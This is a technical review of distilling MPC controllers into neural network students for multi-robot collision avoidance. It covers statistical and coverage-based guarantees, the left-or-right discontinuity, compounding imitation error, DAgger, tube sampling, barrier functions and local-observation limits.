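Hertneck and colleagues could not prove that their student met the tolerance everywhere, so they tested it statistically. They draw a starting state at random and let the student control the system until it reaches the terminal set. At every state along the way they also solve the MPC. The trajectory passes if the two actions never differ by more than the tolerance. Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier for single states, applies here to whole runs. If a share μ of p independent trajectories passes, the true share is, with confidence 1 − β, at least

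μ − √(ln(2/β)/2p).

The student does the driving, so the test includes any drift that its errors cause.

The reactor has two states and one action, the coolant flow, which ranges from 0 to 2. The tolerance was 0.0051. After training on 1.6 million of the teacher's actions, the student passed on 99.87% of 34,980 trajectories, so the true pass rate is at least 99%, with 99% confidence. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core PC. The proof does not cover the about 45 trajectories that failed, though they may not have violated a constraint.

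Stronger guarantees require many more trajectories. Even if every trajectory passes, the inequality requires about 26,500 of them to guarantee a share of 99% and 2.65 million for 99.9%. An exact binomial calculation needs only 4,603 trajectories for 99.9% if none fail, and more if any do.

However much data is used, the guarantee depends on how the starting states were drawn. Hertneck and colleagues drew them uniformly from the feasible set, and their guarantee applies to starting states drawn the same way. The 1% of starting states it does not cover can lie anywhere. In the arena, robots start evenly spaced on a circle, and a uniform draw from all positions has zero probability of producing such a formation. A student could therefore fail from every such formation without affecting the test result. Drawing the test cases from circle formations instead would limit the guarantee to those formations.

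Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, tried the method on a real robot arm with eight states. They refined the test by dividing the total allowance between model error and student error, and by measuring the student's error through its effect on the next state. Under the robust MPC, the arm never came close to hitting an obstacle in thousands of runs. But to make learning easier, they trained the student without external obstacles, so the arm only had to avoid hitting itself. They used about 50 million samples and a network with 20 hidden layers, and the student still met the tolerance at only about 90% of the sampled states. If failures were independent, the student would have about a 0.5% chance of meeting the tolerance at every step of a 50-step run. Nubert and colleagues saw no failures in their experiments, but they acknowledge that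 90% is too low to guarantee whole trajectories.

### Covering the state space

Alsmeier and colleagues replace the statistical test with a bound that holds between the training states as well as at them. Take a state x and a nearby training state x*. The student's error at x has three sources. The teacher's action may change between the two states, by at most L_MPC·‖x − x*‖. The student's may change by at most L_NN·‖x − x*‖. And the student may already be wrong at x*, by at most the largest training error ε_D. The sum stays below ε if x* lies within the coverage radius

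δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN).

An engineer can enforce L_NN during training by scaling down the network's weight matrices after each step to keep the product of their norms below a chosen value. For common activation functions, this product bounds the network's Lipschitz constant.

L_MPC is more difficult because the teacher's action is the result of an optimization. Alsmeier and colleagues use a classical theorem about how optimal solutions depend on parameters. It requires the following at the optimal plan:

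- the gradients of the constraints that the plan touches are linearly independent;
- every constraint that the plan touches has a positive multiplier, so that relaxing it slightly would lower the cost;
- the problem has positive curvature in all directions that these constraints leave free, which makes the plan a strict local optimum.

Under these conditions, x has a neighbourhood in which the same constraints stay active and the plan changes smoothly with the state. The constant L_MPC is valid only inside such a neighbourhood, so the training state x* must also lie in it.

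The conditions fail at some states, for example where a constraint is just about to become active. Alsmeier and colleagues assume that these irregular states have zero volume, like a surface in space, and that bounded random noise with a continuous distribution disturbs every step. The noise therefore has zero probability of putting the system exactly on an irregular state. Under their main theorem, the student almost surely keeps the system in the feasible set and stabilizes it, up to a deviation that depends on the disturbances, provided that the system starts at a regular state and every regular state has a training state that is both within δ of it and in its own neighbourhood.

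The engineer carries out the whole procedure offline. The engineer chooses ε and ε_D, designs the robust MPC, fixes values for both Lipschitz constants and estimates the feasible set. These determine the spacing δ of the training states. The engineer then covers the set with states at this spacing and solves the MPC at each one. The trained network is acceptable if its largest training error and its Lipschitz bound are within the chosen values.

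Alsmeier and colleagues tested this on a simulated stirred-tank reactor with four concentrations as states and one feed concentration as the action. They set ε to 0.05 mol/L, a tenth of the action's range, and ε_D to 0.01. With L_MPC = 3.15 and L_NN = 3.5, the coverage radius was 0.006, and the cover had 6,417,883 training states. A network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons had a largest training error of 0.0014. In 100 runs of 160 steps, each from a new starting state, it violated no constraints, and its largest error was 0.00086, less than a fiftieth of the tolerance. It computed an action in 0.59 ms on average, compared with 20.73 ms for the MPC.

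The bound was evidently very cautious in this example, but it was not fully rigorous. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated L_MPC from finite differences at 10,000 states, and the control law may be steeper at states they did not sample. They also estimated the model's Lipschitz constants numerically and the feasible set on a grid. The theorem guarantees safety if these estimates are true bounds, which sampling alone cannot establish.

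The number of training states is a more serious obstacle for teams of robots. Suppose ε = 0.2 m/s, ε_D = 0.05 m/s, and both the teacher and the student have a Lipschitz constant of 5 per second. The coverage radius is then 0.15/10 = 0.015 m. Three velocity-controlled robots in a plane have six coordinates. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, grid points can be 3 cm apart, and a 10 m arena needs

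(10/0.03)⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁵

of them. With ordinary Euclidean distance, which the reactor example used, a cubic grid needs about 3 × 10¹⁷. Even the smaller number would take one processor about 900,000 years at 20.73 ms per solution. This count assumes fixed goals and obstacles. Acceleration control would double the number of coordinates, and so would letting each robot's goal vary.

Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of states, and suggest dividing up the domain or sampling along trajectories as future work. They also cite methods that replace the network with kernel interpolation. These methods have a uniform error bound if the teacher's control law belongs to a certain class of functions and has a known norm. Such a class usually contains only continuous functions, but the control law of a teacher that avoids obstacles may be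 discontinuous.

### Left or right

The jump in the teacher's action when two robots meet head-on is an example of a general rule that no continuous control law can steer a system around an obstacle to a stable resting point from every starting position. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, gives the example of a dog that has to get around an obstacle to reach a cat and must switch its choice of side somewhere. The rule follows from a theorem of Milnor's that the region from which a continuous law brings a system to a stable resting point has the same topology as a space without holes. The free space around an obstacle has a hole, and so does the set of relative positions of two robots, because it excludes the disc of radius 0.30 m in which they overlap.

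The theorem is about reaching the goal and not about safety. A law that makes every robot stand still is continuous and perfectly safe. But the error bound requires the student to stay close to a teacher that does reach the goal, and then the jump matters. Let the teacher's action jump by J across a surface. Immediately on either side, a continuous student gives almost the same action, so on at least one side its error is J/2 or more. A uniform bound is therefore possible only if

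J ≤ 2ε.

Suppose the teacher moves sideways at 1 m/s, to the left on one side of the surface and to the right on the other. Then J = 2 m/s and ε must be at least 1 m/s. With L = 1, the teacher would have to stay an extra 1 m from every constraint after twenty steps. It would also have to give up half its speed range.

Does the neighbourhood condition solve this? It does rule out one invalid inference, since a training state from which the teacher goes left is no longer evidence about a state from which it goes right. One can also satisfy the condition itself by placing training states on both sides of the surface. Take two of them, each within δ of the same point on the surface. Apart from the jump, the teacher's action changes by at most 2·L_MPC·δ between them. The student's changes by at most 2·L_NN·δ, and each may have a training error of ε_D. Together these give

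J ≤ 2(L_MPC + L_NN)·δ + 2ε_D = 2ε,

the same limit as before. Denser sampling does not help. A steeper student could follow a larger jump between two given training states, but a larger L_NN reduces δ, which moves the training states closer together and requires a steeper student again. If the jump exceeds 2ε, no network can pass both acceptance tests, and the procedure ends without a certificate.

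That failure is at least visible, but only if there are training states on both sides of the jump. Alsmeier and colleagues note that the neighbourhoods can have any shape and that covering the domain does not guarantee a training state in each. A narrow set of states from which the teacher steers between two other robots could fall between the grid points. The estimate of L_MPC may not reveal the jump either. Suppose the jump lies along a straight line across a 10 m arena, parallel to a wall. Finite differences over 0.1 mm in each direction at 10,000 random positions have about an 18% chance of straddling it at least once.

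The teacher's action jumps at a boundary with no thickness, so noise will not put the team exactly on it. The student, however, can change from one action to the other only over some distance, so the words "almost surely" do not help here. With ε = 0.2 m/s, the student must go from at least 0.8 m/s left to at least 0.8 m/s right, which takes at least 0.32 m with a Lipschitz constant of 5 per second. Inside that band, its error exceeds the tolerance and the guarantee fails unless another module checks the action and can fall back on the MPC. The band lies where the robot is heading for an obstacle and has not yet committed to a side.

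For nonconvex problems, Alsmeier and colleagues assume a fixed solution branch, meaning the teacher chooses consistently among equally valid plans as the state changes. For example, a robot could always keep the obstacle on its right. This removes the jump in the teacher's plan directly in front of the obstacle but creates one beside it, where the robot would go almost all the way round from some positions and drive straight to the goal from positions right next to them. The assumption works only on a set of states that does not surround the obstacle, and that set must also be forward invariant.

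### What students do at the jump

Experiments confirm that ordinary imitation does badly when more than one action is optimal. *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2025) begins with a one-dimensional problem in which the actions x and −x are both optimal. A student trained on squared error outputs approximately zero, the average of the two, which is optimal only at x = 0. In a second experiment, a simulated robot moves at constant speed and has to steer around a disc. Over 500 runs of 100 steps, a student trained the same way was inside the disc at 861 time steps.

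Milios and colleagues instead train a network to predict the teacher's optimal cost, including penalties for violated constraints. They then train the student to minimize the immediate cost plus the predicted cost of the next state, rather than to copy the teacher's actions. Going left or right around the disc scores well, but the average of the two actions leads into it and scores badly. The number of time steps inside the disc fell to 108, some of them unavoidable because the robot started too close. They also prove that, with enough data, the student converges to an optimal control law. But the proof assumes that a continuous optimal law exists, and none exists close in front of the disc on its line of symmetry.

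*Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC* (Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger effect on a robot arm with seven joints, which can reach most targets in several ways. In simulation, the MPC reached the target in 93% of runs and a student trained on squared error in only 10%. A diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into one of the teacher's possible solutions in a few steps, succeeded in 96%. In a separate test with a spherical obstacle, the squared-error student satisfied the obstacle constraint to within a 1% tolerance in 80% of cases and the diffusion model in 89%. Drawing 100 solutions and choosing a collision-free one raised the diffusion model's rate to 95%, compared with 100% for the MPC.

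The diffusion model can represent both sides because its action is not a fixed, continuous function of the state, which is also why the coverage bound does not apply to it. The model also needs some memory. Without memory, the arm switched between solutions from one step to the next and moved so jerkily that Marquez Julbe and colleagues could not run the controller on the real robot. They solved this by steering each new sample towards the previous command.

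Controllers with memory can also have provable guarantees. *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space* (2019) notes that the topological obstruction also affects barrier-function methods, and overcomes it by switching between an avoidance controller and one that heads for the goal. The switching has hysteresis, so small disturbances don't cause the vehicle to switch back and forth. The combined controller keeps the vehicle out of a spherical obstacle and brings it to the goal from every permitted starting point.

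A student could use the same idea by taking the chosen side as an additional input. For a fixed side, the teacher's law may well be continuous, and the coverage argument could then apply to each side separately. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) implements part of this idea by having a network propose on which side to pass each obstacle, while an MPC still computes the action. With four relevant obstacles, the controller solves at most two optimizations per control period instead of one for each of the 16 combinations of sides. Twenty robots form 190 pairs, which allows up to 2¹⁹⁰ combinations, so certifying each one separately is infeasible.

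## How a student reaches states its teacher never visited, and how to prevent it

A large team has too many joint states to train a student on a fine grid of them all, so engineers train it on the states the teacher visits. The student may copy the teacher almost perfectly in those states, but in deployment its own errors take the team to others. How far the team strays depends on a quantity that the training loss does not measure.

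### How a small error grows

Suppose a velocity-controlled robot follows one of the teacher's paths. When the robot is d metres to the side of the path, the teacher steers it back at d metres per second, which removes 5% of the displacement in each 0.05 s step. On the path, the student's action has a sideways error of 0.02 m/s, so the first step takes the robot 1 mm off the path. The student has less training data there, so its next error is slightly larger.

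Let the student's error be 0.02 + s·d, always pointing outwards, where s measures how fast the error grows with distance from the path. The displacement then follows

d(next) = (1 + 0.05·(s − 1))·d + 0.001.

With s = 0.5 per second, the factor in front of d is 0.975 and the robot stays within 4 cm of the path. With s = 2 per second, the factor is 1.05 and the displacement after n steps is 0.02·(1.05ⁿ − 1) metres, which is 21 cm after 50 steps and 2.6 m after 100. Both students have the same training loss because their errors are equal on the path, where d = 0.

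This growth is known as compounding error. It is milder when actions are discrete, as in a board game, where Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the error in deployment grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. Their bound depends on how often the student's action differs from the teacher's at all, and a network that outputs velocities differs at practically every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, make this precise with functions that a learner can approximate to within 1/n from n samples but matches exactly with probability zero.

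### Two systems that produce the same data

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that compounding error can be unavoidable in systems that look harmless. Their systems are exponentially stable. If two copies of such a system start in different states and receive different actions, the distance between them after t steps is at most

C·λᵗ·(initial distance) + the sum over earlier steps k of C·λᵗ⁻ᵏ·(difference between the actions at step k),

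with λ < 1, so the effect of every disturbance fades. They require this both of the system without a controller and of the system under the teacher. The learner receives n recorded runs of H steps each. It does not know the dynamics and cannot query the teacher again.

For a certain family of these problems, some learning method achieves an error of order εₙ on the teacher's states, where εₙ shrinks as n grows. But for every method that returns a smooth, deterministic student, at least one problem in the family has an expected deployment cost of at least a constant times

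min{1.05ᴴ·εₙ, 1/(M·L²)}.

Here L bounds the student's slope, M bounds its curvature, and the teacher's cost is zero. The factor 1.05ᴴ is 131 for a run of 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The bound holds no matter how the method uses the recorded runs, and adding the same random noise to the student's action in every state does not help. The large cost occurs with a probability that stays above a fixed constant, so the bound is not explained by rare failures.

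The proof rests on two linear systems that no one can tell apart from the teacher's data. Each has two coordinates, y and z. With one choice of their parameter, the first coordinate follows

- y(next) = 1.25y + 0.375z + u₁ in system 1,
- y(next) = −0.9375y + 0.375z + u₁ in system 2.

Without control, both systems settle to zero. In system 1, the factor 1.25 would make y grow if it acted alone, but z counteracts it. In each system, the teacher sets y to zero in one step. Its action u₁ is −1.25y − 0.375z in system 1 and +0.9375y − 0.375z in system 2. If the recorded runs start with y = 0, then y stays at zero, and u₁ is −0.375z throughout the data for both teachers.

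A student that copies this term removes z from the first equation. Its reaction to y is a guess, a·y, and the first coordinate becomes

y(next) = (1.25 + a)·y or y(next) = (−0.9375 + a)·y.

The two factors differ by 2.1875, so no choice of a brings both below 1 in absolute value. Even the best choice makes y grow in size by about 9% per step in either system. In the full construction, half of the runs start in another region, where the teacher's action is a nonlinear function that n runs determine only up to εₙ. The student's error there first makes y slightly nonzero. A student that always outputs zero would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the teacher.

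Students that randomize their actions in a state-dependent way can do better. For a broad class of them, Simchowitz and colleagues prove only that the deployment error either grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly with n than the training error does. If the system is unstable without control, the factor becomes 2ᴴ for every student, including those with memory, provided the state has enough dimensions.

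They also simulated a four-dimensional version of the stable problem with 8,192 training runs. As training went on, the validation loss fell while the deployment error rose. Over runs of up to 32 steps, purely random actions produced smaller errors than any of the learned students, because the system damps random pushes by itself. A diffusion model did better than an ordinary network. It improved further with action chunking, which means executing four or eight actions in a row before reading the state again, and its error then stopped growing exponentially.

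Less feedback can help because the growth in the example above comes from the loop between the student's guess and the state. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that long enough chunks break this loop when the system is exponentially stable by itself and the student stabilizes at least some simulated version of it. The deployment error is then at most a constant times the training error, however long the run.

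This result is of limited use in the arena. A velocity-controlled robot that someone pushes aside stays where it is, so its displacement does not fade as the result requires. A robot that tracks target positions with a fast inner controller would meet this requirement. But a chunk of eight actions lasts 0.4 s at the arena's control rate, and in that time a robot can travel 0.8 m without reacting to anyone. When Zhang and colleagues tried chunking on a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback, performance collapsed.

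### What changes when the model is available

Simchowitz and colleagues point out that their lower bound for stable systems relies on the learner not knowing the dynamics. A learner who knows the dynamics can restrict the choice to students that stabilize the system. The deployment error is then at most (2 + L)·C/(1 − λ) times the training error. An MPC contains a model of the robots, so the lower bound does not apply to distilling it if the model is correct.

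Ordinary distillation doesn't use that model, though. It fits a network to recorded states and actions, and doesn't favour the student with s = 0.5 over the one with s = 2. To benefit from the model, an engineer has to simulate the student, query the teacher at new states or verify that the student stabilizes the team. Verification over all joint states has the same problem with dimension as the uniform error bound.

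A slightly wrong model is less of a concern here. The two systems above require nearly opposite reactions to y, but if an engineer knows a robot's mass to within 10%, every candidate model accelerates in the same direction under the same push, and one reaction can normally stabilize them all.

The stability assumption is the weaker point for collision avoidance. If a robot starts from two positions 1 mm apart, the teacher may steer it past an obstacle on opposite sides. A few seconds later, the two runs are a metre apart, so C has to be at least 1,000. The starting positions can be arbitrarily close, so no finite C works for all such pairs. A team that has to choose sides is therefore not exponentially stable under its teacher in the sense these theorems use. At best, a local version of the theorems applies once every robot has committed to a side.

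### Querying the teacher where the student goes

The most direct remedy is to collect data at the states the student reaches. DAgger (dataset aggregation), which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents as the interactive extension of plain imitation, does this in rounds. An engineer trains a first student on the teacher's runs, lets it control the robots, and records the states it visits. The teacher computes its action at each of these states, and the engineer adds the new state-action pairs to the data and trains the next student on the full dataset. Labeling the states is laborious for a human teacher, but an MPC solves one optimization problem per state.

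Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the method in 2011 and derived its guarantee from online learning. In each round, the student comes from the data of earlier rounds and then faces the states it visits itself. A training method has no regret if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single student in hindsight. For such a method,

average loss of the students on their own states ≤ loss of the best single student on all the data + regret,

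and the regret goes to zero as the rounds continue. At least one of the students is no worse than the average, so it has a small average error on the states it visits itself. That is the error that matters in deployment, and plain distillation does not control it.

The usual no-regret proofs assume a convex loss, but the loss used to train a neural network is not convex in its weights. Even the best single student may have a large loss, for instance if the teacher's action jumps and no continuous network can reproduce the jump. The student may also reach states where the teacher's optimization has no solution. A teacher with softened constraints, like Wabersich and Zeilinger's, still returns an action there.

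Even when DAgger works perfectly, it bounds only the student's average error. If the teacher is robust to small errors, that average can also bound the probability that the student ever exceeds the teacher's tolerance. Suppose the teacher tolerates errors of up to 0.2 m/s and the student's mean squared error on the states it visits is m. In a run of 1,000 steps, the chance that the error ever exceeds 0.2 m/s is at most 1,000·m/0.04. For this to be below 1%, m must be below 4 × 10⁻⁷, a root-mean-square error of about 0.6 mm/s. The engineer has to estimate m from test runs, which may miss rare large errors, and the result holds only for starting positions drawn from the same distribution as in the tests.

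### Disturbing the teacher

A good teacher avoids near-collisions, and it also corrects small deviations so quickly that few recorded states show how. In the two-system example, the teacher keeps y at exactly zero, so the data contain no examples of recovery.

One way to prevent this is to spread out the training states. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the deployment error of plain imitation then grows only linearly with the length of the run, even for systems that are unstable without control, if the teacher stabilizes them and both controllers are smooth. The proof relies on a strong condition, that at each time step the states have a probability density without steep changes on a convex region containing nearly all of them. If the teacher's robots pass an obstacle on both sides, a convex region that contains both groups also contains the obstacle. A safe teacher never enters the obstacle,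 so the density there is zero and the data cannot meet the condition.

Zhang and colleagues need much less spread. They add random noise to the action that the robot executes but record the action the teacher intended. The noise enters the system through the actions, as the student's errors will, so it moves the state mostly in the directions in which those errors grow fastest and never in directions they cannot reach. In the earlier example, training on such data would penalize a large s, because the data would show how strongly the teacher reacts to a displacement. For a fixed noise level, the student's expected squared deviation from the teacher's run is at most a constant times the number of steps times the training error.

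The data should record the intended actions, because recording the noisy ones ruined the student in their experiments. By their analysis, about half of the runs should also have no noise, because noise shifts the path, and a student trained only on shifted paths keeps an error that more data does not remove. On two simulated walking and running robots, a single round of data collected this way did about as well as DAgger and as DART, an older method that shapes the noise to resemble the student's errors.

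The theorem assumes that the teacher's action has a bounded second derivative. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MPC does not strictly satisfy this, because its action has kinks where a constraint becomes active. They expect the result to extend to piecewise smooth controllers, but extending it to the jumps between left and right is harder.

Random noise also approximates the worst case poorly. Suppose the teacher returns to its path at d metres per second when it is d metres away, and we add independent noise of up to 0.2 m/s at every step. The noise mostly cancels out, so the robot is typically only about 1.8 cm off the path. A student that makes an error of 0.2 m/s in the same direction at every step ends up 20 cm off the path, about ten times as far.

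### Sampling inside the tube

A robust MPC with feedback, like Didier and Zeilinger's, offers a way to reach those outer states without waiting for chance. The set around the planned path in which the feedback keeps the robot is called a tube. Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC using Imitation*, place extra training states at the edge of this tube. The matching action needs no new optimization. For a linear model it is

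u = ū + K·(x − x̄),

where x̄ and ū are the planned state and action and K is the feedback matrix. For nonlinear models, they replace K by the rate at which the MPC's action changes with the state.

They tested the idea on a simulated multirotor with eight states that had to fly a figure of eight in seven seconds. The recorded runs had no wind, but in the test a steady force of 25 to 30% of the vehicle's weight pushed it in a random direction. A run counted as a success if it violated no state constraint.

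| Training data | Success in wind | Demonstrations needed for a first average of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's runs only | 0.0% | not reached |
| DAgger | 97.6% | not reached |
| Teacher's runs with random wind | 98.7% | 15 |
| DAgger with random wind | 99.1% | 20 |
| Teacher's runs plus samples from the inner 5% of the tube | 53.5% | not reached |
| Teacher's runs plus 16 samples per step on the faces of the tube | 99.9% | 1 |
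| Teacher's runs plus 256 samples per step at its corners | 100.0% | 1 |

There were as many samples inside as on the faces, so the difference came from their position. A student trained on one simulated demonstration also flew a real multirotor through wind from several leaf blowers. An earlier paper, *Output Feedback Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation for Robust, Efficient Sensorimotor Policy Learning* (Tagliabue and How, 2022), extended the method to a student that flies using camera images, again with a single demonstration.

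None of this gives the student a formal guarantee. Tagliabue and How estimate the size of the tube from simulated disturbances and rely on a long horizon instead of a terminal set, so even the teacher lacks a complete guarantee. Sixteen points on the faces of a box also give no bound on the student's error between them.

The tube makes a proof easier because the student needs a uniform error bound only inside it. If the student's error stays below r·(1 − λ)/C everywhere within a distance r of the teacher's path, the student never leaves that neighbourhood. Simchowitz and colleagues use a lemma of this kind.

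The earlier example had three velocity-controlled robots and a tolerance of 0.2 m/s, which here applies to each coordinate. If feedback returns each robot to a fixed plan at 5 m/s per metre of displacement, it removes a quarter of the displacement per step. The student's error adds at most 1 cm per step, so the displacement stays below 4 cm in each coordinate. With the same Lipschitz constants as before, training states may be 3 cm apart. Three values per coordinate therefore cover the tube, which makes 3⁶ = 729 states per time step and 72,900 for a five-second crossing. The grid over the whole arena needed 1.4 × 10¹⁵ states.

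The jump between left and right disappears too, since the plan already fixes which side each robot passes on and the feedback around it is continuous. But the plan must leave each pair about 11 cm of extra space, and the certificate covers only one starting formation with one set of goals. If a second plan starts nearby but passes on the other side, its tube overlaps the first plan's tube. In the overlap, the data contain two conflicting actions for the same state, and a student without a record of which plan it is following will average them. The saving also disappears for large teams, since twenty robots have 40 coordinates, which means 3⁴⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, states per time step.

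### Barriers around the training data

The methods so far add training data for the states the student reaches. One can also keep the student away from states unlike those in its training data, the way a control barrier function keeps a system out of unsafe states.

A density model, which estimates how common a state and action are in the training data, is not enough for this. A robot can be in a familiar state, take a familiar action and still be heading for states the teacher never visited, just as it can be at a safe distance from a wall and going too fast to stop. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, therefore combine the density with the dynamics. Let E(x, u) be the negative logarithm of the training density, so that rare pairs have high values. Their function satisfies

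G(x, u) = max{E(x, u), min over u′ of G(f(x, u), u′)}.

G measures how rare the rarest moment is on the most familiar future that starts with action u. If a controller starts with G below some level and always picks actions that keep it there, the density never falls below the corresponding floor. Wiltz and colleagues construct H the same way, but with distance in place of familiarity and a finite horizon instead of an infinite one. The guarantee holds for the exact G. In practice, G is learned from the same limited data as the student, and Kang and colleagues note that training it can also suffer from distribution shift.

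Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, train a barrier function B from safe demonstrations alone. The training loss pushes B above zero at demonstrated states and penalizes violations of the barrier condition at every demonstrated state-action pair. Training also requires states where B should be negative, which the demonstrations don't contain. So they train a second network to estimate how likely each action is in a given state, draw random actions, keep the unlikely ones and simulate each for one step. They label the resulting states unsafe. At run time, a safety filter enforces the barrier condition for B. The method works from camera images, using a learned state representation and learned dynamics.

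In the first of two simulations, a disc-shaped robot moved around a square obstacle in a 10 m room under a controller that headed straight for its goal. The filter cut the time the robot spent in collision or outside the room from 46.7% to 0.3%. In the second, a car drove along a corridor with four corners under a controller that never turned, and the filter cut the time in collision from 81.0% to 1.6%. A filter that only rejected unlikely actions left these failure rates at 2.5% and 8.8% at its strictest setting and interfered more in both tasks, which supports the case for including the dynamics. However, both reference controllers ignored obstacles, so the tests are weak evidence about a distilled student that rarely errs.

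Castañeda and colleagues state that their filter has no invariance guarantee, because training encourages the barrier conditions only at a finite set of points. The labels are also rough, since an action can be unlikely either because the demonstrator avoided a danger or because the demonstrator never needed it. For example, if a teacher seldom stops in open space, a full stop there may be labeled unsafe.

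Both methods have a more basic limit, because a state near the training data is not necessarily safe for the student. In the earlier example, the state from which the student drove two robots into each other can itself be in the training set. A state far from the data can also be safe, as when twenty robots stand far apart in a formation the teacher never recorded.

A minimum density does not guarantee that the coverage assumption of Gadipudi and colleagues holds, which limits how often the student visits each region. The minimum excludes very rare states but does not limit how long the team stays in a moderately rare one. A deadlocked team can spend most of a run in a single state, and if the student's error is large there, it will be large for most of the run even if the average error over the training data is small.

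Distance to the training data is a more useful basis for a barrier function than data density. A barrier function that kept the team within the coverage radius of a training state, and on the same side of any jump as that state, would keep the robust teacher's guarantee valid at every step. It is a CBF only if every covered state has an allowed action that leads to another covered state. Inside a fully covered tube, the feedback law provides such an action, but around scattered demonstrations there may be none.

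## What is lost when robots see only their surroundings

The methods described so far let the student use the joint state, as the teacher does. In the arena, each robot's copy of the student receives only local observations. However well the training data cover the state space, the student cannot always match the teacher's action, because that action may depend on something the robot cannot observe.

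### One observation, several teacher actions

Suppose two velocity-controlled robots meet head-on, each with its goal straight ahead. To pass, both must keep to their own right or both to their own left. The teacher chooses the side based on the position of a third robot that neither can see. In half of the training examples both robots sidestep right at 1 m/s, and in the other half they sidestep left at the same speed. Their observations are the same in both halves, so a student trained to minimize squared error outputs the average sideways velocity, which is zero.

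Unlike at the jump in front of an obstacle, the student's input here is identical in both cases, so even the steepest network gives the same action. DAgger doesn't help either, because the labels it adds are correct but still contradict each other. Write κᵢ(x) for the teacher's action for robot i, and o for what that robot observes. For any teacher, and any deterministic student that acts on o alone,

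average of ‖π(o) − κᵢ(x)‖² ≥ variance of κᵢ(x),

where both sides range over the joint states x that look like o to the robot.

Choosing a side at random avoids the useless average, but the two robots choose independently. Half the time, one goes to its right and the other to its left, so they end up on the same side of the room and still block each other. Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization*, point out that this lack of coordination would remain even if every robot saw everything. In their example, three agents must each name a number so that the sum is 10. A centralized teacher has the first agent pick 3 or 4 at random, gives the second 3, and has the third supply the rest. Students that copy each agent's behaviour separately succeed only 50% of the time, because the third no longer knows what the first has picked.

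Li and colleagues restrict the teacher to behaviour that the students can copy. The teacher chooses the agents' actions one after another, taking earlier choices into account, and improves by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). The students imitate the teacher after every update, and a penalty stops it from moving too far from what they have learned. Li and colleagues prove that the students' expected reward never falls from one round to the next, but only for an idealized version in which every agent sees the full state.

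The method beat all the other methods whose agents act independently on 32 of 43 tasks. In a harder version of the number game, with three agents, 30 numbers to choose from and a bonus for being unpredictable, it scored 157 out of at most 200. Plain distillation scored 76, although the centralized method it copied scored 125 when trained alone. But a standard method with no teacher scored 158, so the result is better evidence against plain distillation than for having a teacher. The theorem is also about reward, in which a collision counts only as much as its penalty.

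An engineer can similarly restrict an MPC by adding a traffic rule, such as always passing on the right. The students can copy this rule because it doesn't depend on the third robot. However, the teacher then plans a longer route whenever passing on the left would have been shorter.

### How much error is unavoidable

A traffic rule settles the side but not the speed. Gadipudi and colleagues calculate how much of the error in speed no student can remove when the teacher is a safety filter. Let v be the speed at which robot i intends to approach robot j, and w the speed at which j intends to approach i, with negative values for moving away. The barrier condition limits their combined speed of approach to αh. If v + w is larger than that, the filter makes the smallest possible correction, which takes half of the excess from each robot. Robot i may then approach at

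v − ½(v + w − αh) = ½(v − w + αh).

Robot i knows its own intention v and can measure h, but w depends on the neighbour's goal and on the neighbour's other neighbours. If only this one constraint is active and the speed limits do not interfere, the variance of the filter's action, given what robot i sees, is a quarter of the variance of w. Therefore

average squared error ≥ ¼ · Var(w | o).

Suppose a neighbour's intended velocity, w, is equally likely to be +1 or −1 m/s. The variance is 1, so the root-mean-square error is at least 0.5 m/s, however much data the engineer collects. The neighbour's last velocity, which Gadipudi and colleagues' student controllers can observe, makes w easier to guess and lowers the bound. The bound reaches zero only if the observation determines w.

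A robust teacher would have to plan more conservatively to allow for an error of this size. For velocity-controlled robots, its plan would need an extra 0.5 m of distance after twenty steps.

The student with the smallest average error can also be unsafe. Suppose the two robots are at the edge of the safe set, with h = 0, and robot i intends to approach at 1.5 m/s. If the neighbour intends to approach at 1 m/s, the filter lets robot i approach at 0.25 m/s and makes the neighbour back away at the same speed. If the neighbour intends to leave at 1 m/s, robot i may approach at 1.25 m/s. The student approaches at 0.75 m/s in both cases. In the first case the neighbour backs away at only 0.25 m/s, so the robots close in at 0.5 m/s when they must not get any closer.

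### Splitting the barrier condition

A safe student doesn't have to match the filter, since it is enough that the two robots together satisfy the barrier condition. If vᵢ and vⱼ are the speeds at which they actually approach each other, the condition is

vᵢ + vⱼ ≤ αh,

and it holds whenever vᵢ ≤ ½αh and vⱼ ≤ ½αh. Each robot can check its own half from the distance to its neighbour and its own velocity, without knowing what the neighbour intends.

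In the last example, robot i would stop approaching. Its root-mean-square difference from the filter would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 m/s, but its half of the condition would hold in both cases. Imitation error is therefore a poor measure of safety for a student with local sensing. The measurements of Gadipudi and colleagues agree with this. The joint action of five of their velocity-controlled robots had a root-mean-square difference of 0.40 m/s from the filter's, while the largest group of residuals averaged only 0.05 m/s.

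The margin also leaves room for small errors. Two robots touch at h = −0.2 m, where each robot's half of the constraint requires it to back away at ½ · 3 · 0.2 = 0.3 m/s. If each robot violates its half by less than 0.3 m/s, both are still backing away at that point, so they never touch. Gadipudi and colleagues prove this for velocity control, and their proof accounts for the 0.05 s steps. A student has to keep its error within this allowance for every neighbour at every step, but the robots need to agree only on the rule.

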